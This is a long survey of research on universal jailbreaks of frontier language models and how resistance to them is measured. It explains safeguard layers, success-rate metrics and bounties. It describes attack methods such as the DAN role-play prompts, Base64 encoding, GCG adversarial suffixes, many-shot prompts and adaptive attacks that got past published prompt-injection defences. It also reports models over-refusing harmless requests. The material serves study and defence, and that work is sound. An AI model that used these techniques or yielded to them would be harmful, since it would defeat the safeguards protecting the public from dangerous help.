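# Universal jailbreak resistance in frontier AI models since 2022

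## What a universal jailbreak is and how resistance is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn is dangerous. Their developers therefore train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe or working ransomware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers had described related attacks on neural networks years earlier, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, knew of no deep-learning model in production that fully withstood such attacks.

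A universal jailbreak is one reusable attack that gets a model to comply with most or all of a set of forbidden requests. Most jailbreaks achieve much less, such as getting one offensive paragraph out of a chatbot with a trick that fails on the next request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's attacks on frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) contrasts such one-offs with a recipe that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information.

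Universality matters because the worst harms take many steps. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon has to acquire materials, process them, purify the product and scale up, and needs a correct answer at each stage. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that a model gives a non-expert serious help only if it answers reliably (a novice cannot spot a wrong answer), answers nearly every question the project raises, and answers in specific detail. The paper illustrates this with a process of N sequential steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. That was the best rate achieved by any of the paper's red teamers (people invited to attack a system in order to test it). In the simplest version, every step needs a detailed answer, so the chance of completing the process is 0.6 to the power N: about 8% for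 five steps, 0.6% for ten, and one in 27,000 for twenty. As a universal jailbreak pushes the 60% towards 100%, this protection disappears. The paper calls the model illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection, since a real attacker can look up a missing step in a textbook or ask a different model.

Jailbreak resistance is distinct from alignment, which is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is attacking it. A model that behaves well with ordinary users may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, and a developer can put strong filters around a model whose alignment nobody has verified.

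### The layers a request passes through

Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides them into three kinds. System safeguards stop people who can use a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards stop some people from using the model at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear.

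A developer can limit who has access to a model before anyone sends a request. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of vetted partners who work on cyber defence.

An input classifier then screens each request to a well-defended public model. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic generates synthetic examples from written rules and trains its classifiers on them. Ideally the input classifier reads the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over.

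If the request gets through, it reaches the model, which may refuse because refusal training has taught it to turn down harmful requests. Refusal training is the oldest layer of defense and, on many systems, the only strong one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of developers' safeguards by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that models set to reason for longer before answering are generally harder to jailbreak, partly because they have more opportunity to notice that something is wrong.

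Further checks run while the model writes. A developer can screen the hidden reasoning that precedes the visible answer. It can also use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers passing through its network. Timm and colleagues expect probes to be harder to evade than text filters in many cases, because disguised wording changes the model's processing of a request less than it changes the text. An output classifier reads the answer. The one Sharma and colleagues built estimates after each token, or word fragment, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a set level.

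One layer can catch attacks that another misses. An output classifier that sees only an encoded answer may not detect anything harmful, so Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code. Resistance also depends on how the layers are connected. One entrant in Anthropic's bounty seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the company traced the result to a deployment bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output.

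The last layer works after the conversation is over. Developers search their records for patterns of misuse, review accounts that repeatedly trigger classifiers, ban some of them, and fix the vulnerabilities they find. A test that scores only the model's replies doesn't measure this layer, although this layer could be what stops a real attacker, who may need hundreds of attempts.

Most safeguards protect some misuse domains (categories of harmful request, such as biological, chemical or cyber) better than others, because developers defend and test each domain separately. A classifier trained on one domain may do nothing for another. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have few of these safeguards in practice. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, basic techniques cheaply remove their refusal training, users can switch off any added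 monitor, and developers cannot patch copies they do not host.

Stricter safeguards cause more over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only that margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which annoyed programmers. Any claim about resistance therefore needs to include an over-refusal rate. The prototype that withstood Anthropic's bounty, for example, would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the company's chatbot.

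### How many answers make a jailbreak universal

Testers agree that a universal jailbreak must work across most of a domain, but they differ on how many requests it must work on and how good each answer must be.

For its bounty, Anthropic wrote ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a single jailbreak had to get answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues listed the key facts usually found in answers from a model that had never had refusal training, scored each new answer against that list, and accepted it if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's score. None of the 113 reports cleared all ten questions. Nine cleared more than six, but under the all-ten rule they count the same as reports that cleared none. When Sharma and colleagues required similar detail instead of half the detail, no report cleared more than five questions.

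A week-long public demonstration followed in February 2025, with eight questions on chemical weapons. Four participants cleared all eight, but Anthropic accepted only one of their jailbreaks as universal. It called another borderline because its finder had fed the model parts of one answer and substantially reworked the prompt for several questions. Besides counting the questions cleared, testers therefore have to decide how much an attack can change from one request to the next and still count as the same attack.

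OpenAI's rule is stricter on that point. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked for one prompt that answered all ten of its biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and offered a smaller prize to a team that did so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the wording but cut the list to five questions, which makes the requirement to answer all of them easier to meet.

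Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains and call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of them (54 requests) in any one domain. Elsewhere they write "greater than 75%", which would require 55. Three automated graders have to agree on each success: the answer must comply with the request, stay on the subject, and contain at least half of the harmful content on a prepared list.

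Experts at the UK AI Security Institute look for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and reliably extracts forbidden information "with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards". Unlike FAR.AI, whose threshold emphasizes the number of answers, the institute publishes no required number and emphasizes their quality.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an attack on a model's chemistry safeguards succeeds on 58 of 72 requests, or 81%. On a bounty list of ten questions from the same domain, it gets eight answers, and the input classifier blocks the other two questions. Those eight answers contain about 60% of the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

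| Threshold | How the invented attack does | Universal? |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of a domain's requests (Timm and colleagues) | 58 of 72 | Yes |
| All ten questions, at half detail (Sharma and colleagues) | 8 of 10 | No |
| All five questions on a shorter list (OpenAI) | 5 of 5, if neither blocked question is on it | Yes, with luck |
| Accuracy close to an unsafeguarded model (UK AI Security Institute) | About 60% of the detail | Probably not |

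An attack that works on 80% of requests has about a 33% chance of succeeding on all five questions in a random draw, 17% for eight questions and 11% for ten. Questions on real lists also vary in difficulty. In Anthropic's bounty, testers succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than thirty, so the choice of questions can decide whether an attack passes as easily as the number of questions can.

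### Attack success rates, hours, dollars and prizes

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of forbidden requests, that yield a harmful answer. It is easy to compute, and easy to compare if the tester first subtracts the rate at which a system gives harmful answers without a jailbreak. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the work of an industry consortium that builds shared tests, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful prompts twice, once plainly and once inside known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suspect that some systems may reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when it is harmless. They advise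 reading such scores next to a measure of capability, since a system that does nothing would also count as safe.

A jailbreak success rate can depend at least as much on the attacks tested as on the model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude models that had refusal training but no classifiers on two sets of prompts. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time on a sample from their bounty and 86% of the time on a set of machine-generated attacks. The bounty entrants had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers, so even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time on that sample. The researchers had filtered the machine-generated set to keep only prompts that worked on such a model.

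An average success rate can also hide a universal jailbreak. If one of a hundred attacks works on every request in a domain and the other 99 always fail, the average is 1%, even though that one attack is enough to defeat the system's safeguards throughout the domain. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures for attacks that come in many variants. The variant sensitivity measure is the best variant's rate minus the mean rate, divided by the best, so a value near 1 means that the published number came from an unusually successful variant. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks, which matters because an attacker can try more than one. Two variants that each succeed on 40% of requests have a union coverage of 40% if they break the same requests and 80% if they break different ones.

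The measured success rate also depends on the grader, which is usually another language model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that graders use different scales and cut-offs, and that every harmless answer wrongly marked as harmful raises the success rate. Errors in the other direction can be larger. Timm and colleagues checked their graders against human labels on 600 replies and found that the graders marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that truly worked on 80% of requests would score about 62%, below the FAR.AI threshold of 75%. To score 75%, it would need a true success rate of about 98%.

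Most published attack success rates come from static attacks, which are fixed in advance. Determined attackers use adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to how the defence behaves, so a low success rate for old prompts is weak evidence that the defence will stop new ones.

Time to jailbreak deals with that problem by measuring how many hours a human expert needs to find a universal jailbreak of a given system. AISI's experts needed ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. Davies himself calls the measure a "pretty rough metric". The result depends on who is attacking, what tools they have built and whether a public attack works, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. Attackers also get better, so defences may have become stronger even when the time stays the same.

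"Hours" can measure different things in this literature. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants in their bounty spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants. They counted the blocks of time in which users were active and calibrated against what participants reported, and they acknowledge that the result may be too high. The total measures a crowd's unsuccessful effort, so comparing it with AISI's seven hours does not show that the Anthropic prototype was more than six hundred times harder to break.

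Resistance can be measured by the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimated this cost by assembling 67 known techniques and running 1,000 random combinations of them against each model. Their estimates for the flagship models differ by more than a hundredfold. For models where they found no universal jailbreak, the estimate is a statistical lower limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, stresses that the estimates measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. They are based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and chooses combinations at random. When an experienced red teamer chose the combinations, the yield on the vulnerable models rose roughly tenfold. The search leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended targets, so the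 estimates are least informative for the models where they are highest.

Bounties come closest to a real contest between attackers and defenders, but their results are the hardest to interpret. An unclaimed prize may mean that the safeguards held, or that the people able to break them spent their time elsewhere. OpenAI has since doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from $25,000 to $50,000, and a result at one reward is weak evidence about the other. Anthropic's bounty paid out once an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted one, so participants had no incentive to extract more. The safeguards in the February 2025 demonstration held for five of its seven days, so a five-day contest would have recorded no breaks. Some contest conditions favour the attacker. In the demonstration, an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was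 good enough, which someone planning a poisoning could not rely on. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in normal service.

Results from different testers, such as ten minutes for an AISI target, thousands of unsuccessful hours at Anthropic and a five-figure cost at FAR.AI, can't be placed on a single scale. AISI's experts invent new attacks, while the FAR.AI search recombines old ones, so a system could resist every combination in the search and still be broken by a specialist in an afternoon. Results depend on the domain as much as on the tester. Davies's team took about five hours to break one model on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Comparisons are safer within a single exercise that uses the same attackers, requests and threshold. When Timm and colleagues tried other ways of estimating their costs,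 the dollar figures changed but the ranking of the models did not.

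## Published experiments on attacking safety-trained models

The first jailbreaks of ChatGPT needed no technical skill. In December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release, a 22-year-old student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked it to play "DAN" ("do anything now"), a character free of OpenAI's rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), some users found within days that the prompt no longer worked, so they reworded it until it did and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking the chatbot to pretend was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a game that penalised it for leaving the role. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* described this as something like an arms race. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN. It said at the time that it updated the model weekly, but the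 main evidence that it was patching these prompts is that they kept failing.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites up to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most contributors posted only one, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers tested prompts from the main families of jailbreak on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, using questions from 13 forbidden categories. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The best single prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

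The November version looked much safer, but it seems to have learned to recognise jailbreak prompts more than harmful requests. It also refused to answer 1 + 1 when Shen and colleagues put the sum inside the old prompts. Small random changes to 10% of the words brought the best prompt's success rate back up to 85.7%, usually within a few attempts.

These averages overstate the danger, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, including nearly all of those about political lobbying. The illegal activity category is more informative. The March version answered 5% of those questions when asked plainly, 52% on average with a jailbreak, and all of them with the most effective one.

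### Two explanations for the failures

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that jailbreak prompts work because refusal training fails in two ways, and they tested this explanation by building new attacks from it.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, the prompt may include a harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply agreeably. The model tends to follow it because its developers penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation, so the model goes on to answer. On this account, DAN worked because it combined detailed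 instructions with a required opening.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, covers far more kinds of input than refusal training does, so the model picks up abilities that refusal training did not address. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read and answer them, probably because nobody had trained it to refuse requests in that form.

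"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) describes tests of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 using 30 ways of presenting a request, including a control that sent it unchanged. The main set had 32 requests from the developers' own safety testing: 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The researchers then ran the three best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude with 317 new requests that both models refused when asked plainly. They labelled every reply by hand.

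Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests in the main set and Claude answered none. The strongest attack, which combined several simple techniques, got GPT-4 to answer 94% and Claude 81%, and it did about as well on the new requests (93% and 87%). For all three models, at least one attack worked on every request in the main set. Only the single-attack figures measure a universal jailbreak, because the result for all attacks together can count a different attack for each request.

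Some of the comparisons were designed to test the explanation. Replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting cut that attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%. Another attack used instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and reversing them cut its success rate from 25% to zero. These results are good evidence that the details of the prompts matter, but weaker evidence about the training process, which Wei and colleagues could not inspect because the models were proprietary.

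Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. A popular role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 failed on every request to Claude, which refused even a harmless question inside such prompts. Claude remained vulnerable to attacks that used no role play, which shows the limits of patching.

Wei and colleagues argued from these results that increasing the size of models would not by itself make them resistant. More data and computing power leave the conflict between objectives in place, and they add abilities that refusal training has to cover. The Base64 attack succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not understand the requests, and 34% of the time on the more capable GPT-4. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode a message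 cannot detect harmful content in it. They call this condition safety-capability parity.

The evidence on scale was mixed even then, because the same role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 75% of requests to GPT-4. The claim about filters is also a little too strong. A filter can block attempts to set up a code without decoding the message, as Sharma and colleagues' does, if the developer accepts some over-refusal. *Jailbroken*'s warning that combinations of simple attacks might be the hardest to defend against, because there are so many of them, has held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks can succeed even when a model resists each technique on its own.

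### Searching for attacks automatically

Wei and colleagues still relied mainly on human ideas. A few weeks later Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, handed the work to a search algorithm. They added a short string of tokens to a harmful request and searched for the string that made the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. In mathematical terms, they minimised the loss

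L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + string).

To make the string universal, they added up the losses for 25 different requests and looked for one string that lowered the total.

Text comes in separate tokens, so an algorithm can't adjust it by tiny amounts as it can the pixels of an image. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) instead uses the model's gradients, which estimate how each possible change would affect the loss, to pick promising replacements for individual tokens. It tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats this 500 times. Calculating gradients requires the model's parameters, so an outsider can only run the search on open-weight models.

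On those models it worked very well. A string optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 84% of those to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The surprise was that strings optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters were secret. Zou and colleagues tried 388 requests on each:

| Model | Request alone | Best single string | Any of the strings |
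|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The middle column is a better measure of universality than the last, which gives the attacker several tries with different strings and, for PaLM-2, counts the best of eight replies. In the middle column, only GPT-3.5 exceeds the 75% that FAR.AI now requires. A reply counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, even if the content would not have helped anyone.

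Zou and colleagues noticed that the newer models resisted attacks better, but they were cautious about concluding that alignment was making models more robust. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and others trained on its output, which would make Claude look more robust by comparison. Claude's chat interface also seemed to run a content filter before the model saw the request. With some manual preparation in the conversation, the researchers still got a harmful answer out of Claude 2.

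The GCG researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their adversarial strings before publishing, and expected the printed examples to stop working. The method has outlasted those examples. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a successful attack on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. In its tests, larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones, and attacks still transferred poorly between models.

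*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives recent figures on transfer for prompt injection, a related attack in which the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email. Strings optimised on one small model in the Qwen family succeeded about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the drop since 2023 is large, and strings built for one family now rarely work on another. The results reveal little about attacks that people design for GPT-5 itself. Keeping a model's parameters secret also helps protect it from the gradient search.

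### Defences tested against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made a determined attempt to break 12 published defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past all 12, in most cases with a success rate above 90%. The majority of the defences had originally reported rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, tests them against the defence, keeps the promising ones and revises them. The team ran this loop with gradients, with a language model that they trained by rewarding it for successful attacks, with a genetic algorithm whose mutations came from a language model, and with more than 500 people in an online contest. They chose whichever attack they expected to suit the defence and checked the successes by hand.

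| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attack examples | 96% |
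| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a dummy task | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were built mainly to stop jailbreaks. The other ten defences were tested against prompt injection, so the paper is broader evidence about how people evaluate defences than about universal jailbreaks. The rates are also not comparable between rows, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could.

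The old and new figures differ because of how researchers had been testing. Many defences learn from published attacks and are then evaluated on other published attacks, so a good score may only mean that the two collections are similar. People also wrote those prompts to beat earlier models, without knowing anything about the new defence. Some researchers do run an automatic search, but they often use an off-the-shelf algorithm such as GCG with a small budget. In most machine learning, a system that handles 95% of familiar cases is useful even if it fails on unusual ones, but people attacking a security system look for the unusual ones on purpose.

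MELON defends an AI agent by running it twice, once on the user's real request and once on a dummy task. It blocks any action the agent takes in both runs, on the assumption that the action came from instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. This works as long as the hidden instructions have the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues gave their attack search a description of MELON, and it soon found instructions that took effect only in the real run. A fixed set of older attacks is unlikely to include this trick, because there was no reason to invent it before MELON existed.

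The detectors, by contrast, failed because many of the successful injections read like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. Three of the four detectors were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model, the mismatch Wei and colleagues had warned about. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attackers.

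Even adaptive attacks can be weak tests of a defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Its adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against a group of defences that included MetaSecAlign and MELON, both of which Nasr and colleagues had broken at least 95% of the time. The models and tasks differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a defence tested only against the weaker attack would have looked twice as strong as it was. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence is robust, and that evaluators can at most try hard to break it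 and fail.

People were still better than algorithms at attacking the models. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. Comparing a crowd with one program favors the humans, but the result means developers cannot rely on automated attacks alone.

Other researchers have largely accepted the argument. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It also describes a separate attack on Circuit Breakers, in which Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate by making three changes to the attack used in the defence's original evaluation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on activation probes for Google's models, cites Nasr and colleagues for the finding that adaptive attacks bypass most existing guardrails. Separate tests address whether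 the larger classifier systems that companies have since deployed hold up better.

### What laboratory rates reveal about deployed systems

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and careful comparisons can show what causes it. Success rates measured in a laboratory are harder to apply to real products, and even two laboratory rates may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an earlier study of Llama 2, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, which varied the model's settings, and 31% for GCG. The study's attack had 392 attempts at each request, and GCG had one. If a model gives a harmful answer only 1% of the time, 392 attempts have about a 98% chance of producing at least one.

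Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that made its replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was harmful. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may therefore have come from repeated attempts, which some attacks, such as best-of-N methods, use deliberately.

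The test prompts can also be flawed. In the collection behind those 17 jailbreaks, models answered between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful prompts without any jailbreak. Some of the prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about politics and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

Graders further distort results if they make different mistakes on different models. The expected measured success rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%, so the first looks safer. This matters because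 many studies rely on success rates alone, including 20 of the 28 compared in *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on jailbreaks.

Deployed systems also differ from laboratory targets in ways that help the defender. Most of these experiments attacked a model, or a model with one added defence, with no one banning accounts or reviewing logs. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and sometimes gave it the detector's confidence score, which a product would not normally reveal. They say they tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their table counts an attack that takes a cluster of processors a whole day the same as one that takes a minute. Extra layers can greatly reduce an attack's success. When Shen and colleagues added OpenAI's moderation tool to GPT-3.5, the success rate of the most effective prompt fell by 43 percentage points,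 though the average over all the jailbreaks fell by only 9.

Other differences help the attacker. A real attacker can spend months on a single product, as some of the Reddit and Discord users did, while a researcher usually has a fixed budget. The published rates also measure a limited kind of success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer without grading its accuracy, and the example they print is a request for tools to cut down a stop sign. A high rate on such requests shows that an attack can get past refusal training, but not that it would get reliable answers about a biological weapon, where the model may know less and the developer may have added stronger safeguards.

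## Attacks that gain from longer contexts or more attempts

Some jailbreaks need little ingenuity and become more effective as the attacker writes longer prompts or sends more of them. In both cases, researchers have fitted simple curves to the results. Defenders can use these curves to estimate how a model that looks safe in a small test would fare against a much larger attack. The curves also help show whether a new defence stops an attack or only increases the prompt length or number of attempts it needs.

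### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that context windows held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023. About a year later, the largest windows could hold several novels.

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits long context windows by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then asking the real question at the end. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five of these exchanges but worked consistently with 256. For requests for malicious help, such as weapons or disinformation, the share of harmful replies was still rising at the longest prompts they tested, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

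Anil and colleagues favour an explanation based on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model that reads a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word, even without an instruction to do so. A long run of compliant answers sets a pattern in the same way, and with enough examples the pattern outweighs refusal training. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) compares the effect to temporary fine-tuning. Each added example moves the model's internal representation of the final question further from the region associated with refusal, although the model's parameters don't change.

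Anil and colleagues found that the attack follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E is the average over many questions. The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and shrinks as it becomes more likely. C sets the starting height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is its floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic scales, with an intercept that depends on C and a steepness of α. Measuring probabilities lets the researchers see an attack gaining strength while harmful answers are still too rare to appear in a sample of replies.

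"Many-shot Jailbreaking" (2024) tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B with yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. All five models followed a power law in the number of examples in the prompt, and about 128 examples were enough to make each of them adopt the harmful answers. Agreeing with a psychopath's opinions is much easier than explaining how to build a weapon, so the comparison across developers is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about danger. Ordinary tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia and common-sense reasoning, also produced power laws. This supports the link to in-context learning and suggests that it could be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability.

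Anil and colleagues compared several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all with the same kind of training, and found that the larger ones were easier to attack, with a higher α and fewer examples needed. Tests of GCG have found larger models harder to attack. Unlike GCG, Anil and colleagues' attack relies on the model learning from its prompt, and models that learn faster from prompts in general also learn faster from malicious ones.

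The attack can also come close to being universal. An attacker who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to have hundreds of correct answers about it to use as examples, but examples on other topics may work. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content, the attack failed with examples drawn only from discrimination, whereas examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. They suggest that a long enough prompt with diverse enough examples might serve as one jailbreak for many topics, though they did not test this on questions that require expert knowledge.

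### Why the slope matters more than the intercept

A defence can raise the curve, so that the attacker starts further from success, or flatten it, so that each added example helps less. If α is 0.5, K is zero, and the attack starts to work once C · n^(−α) falls to an eighth of its starting value, the attacker needs 64 examples, because the square root of 64 is 8. If training doubles C, the curve has to fall to a sixteenth of its new starting value, which takes 256 examples. Training that halves α and leaves C unchanged raises the requirement to 4,096 examples, and training that brings α to zero makes the attack useless at any length.

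Anil and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training changed only the intercept. Supervised training, in which a model learns from sample replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own replies, both made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither reduced α. The researchers also trained a model directly against the attack, teaching it to respond safely to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. When they tested it with up to 30, α was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts didn't reduce α either.

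In the hypothetical example above, a context window four times as long would cancel the benefit of doubling C, and windows grew far more than that in 2023 alone. Still, the required number of examples rises exponentially with the intercept, so Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a product with a fixed limit on prompt length. They worry that an attacker can lower the intercept again by adding another jailbreak. Adding the agreeable opening from Wei and colleagues' tests made many-shot prompts more effective at every length, while adding a GCG string gave mixed results.

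The most effective defense in this study was placing text before and after the user's prompt to warn the model about jailbreaks. This cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2% on requests for deceptive content, while starting the prompt with examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary use to later work. They measured the 2% with their standard attack, so an attacker who knew about the warning might do better. Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing and announced that it had put mitigations into its own systems.

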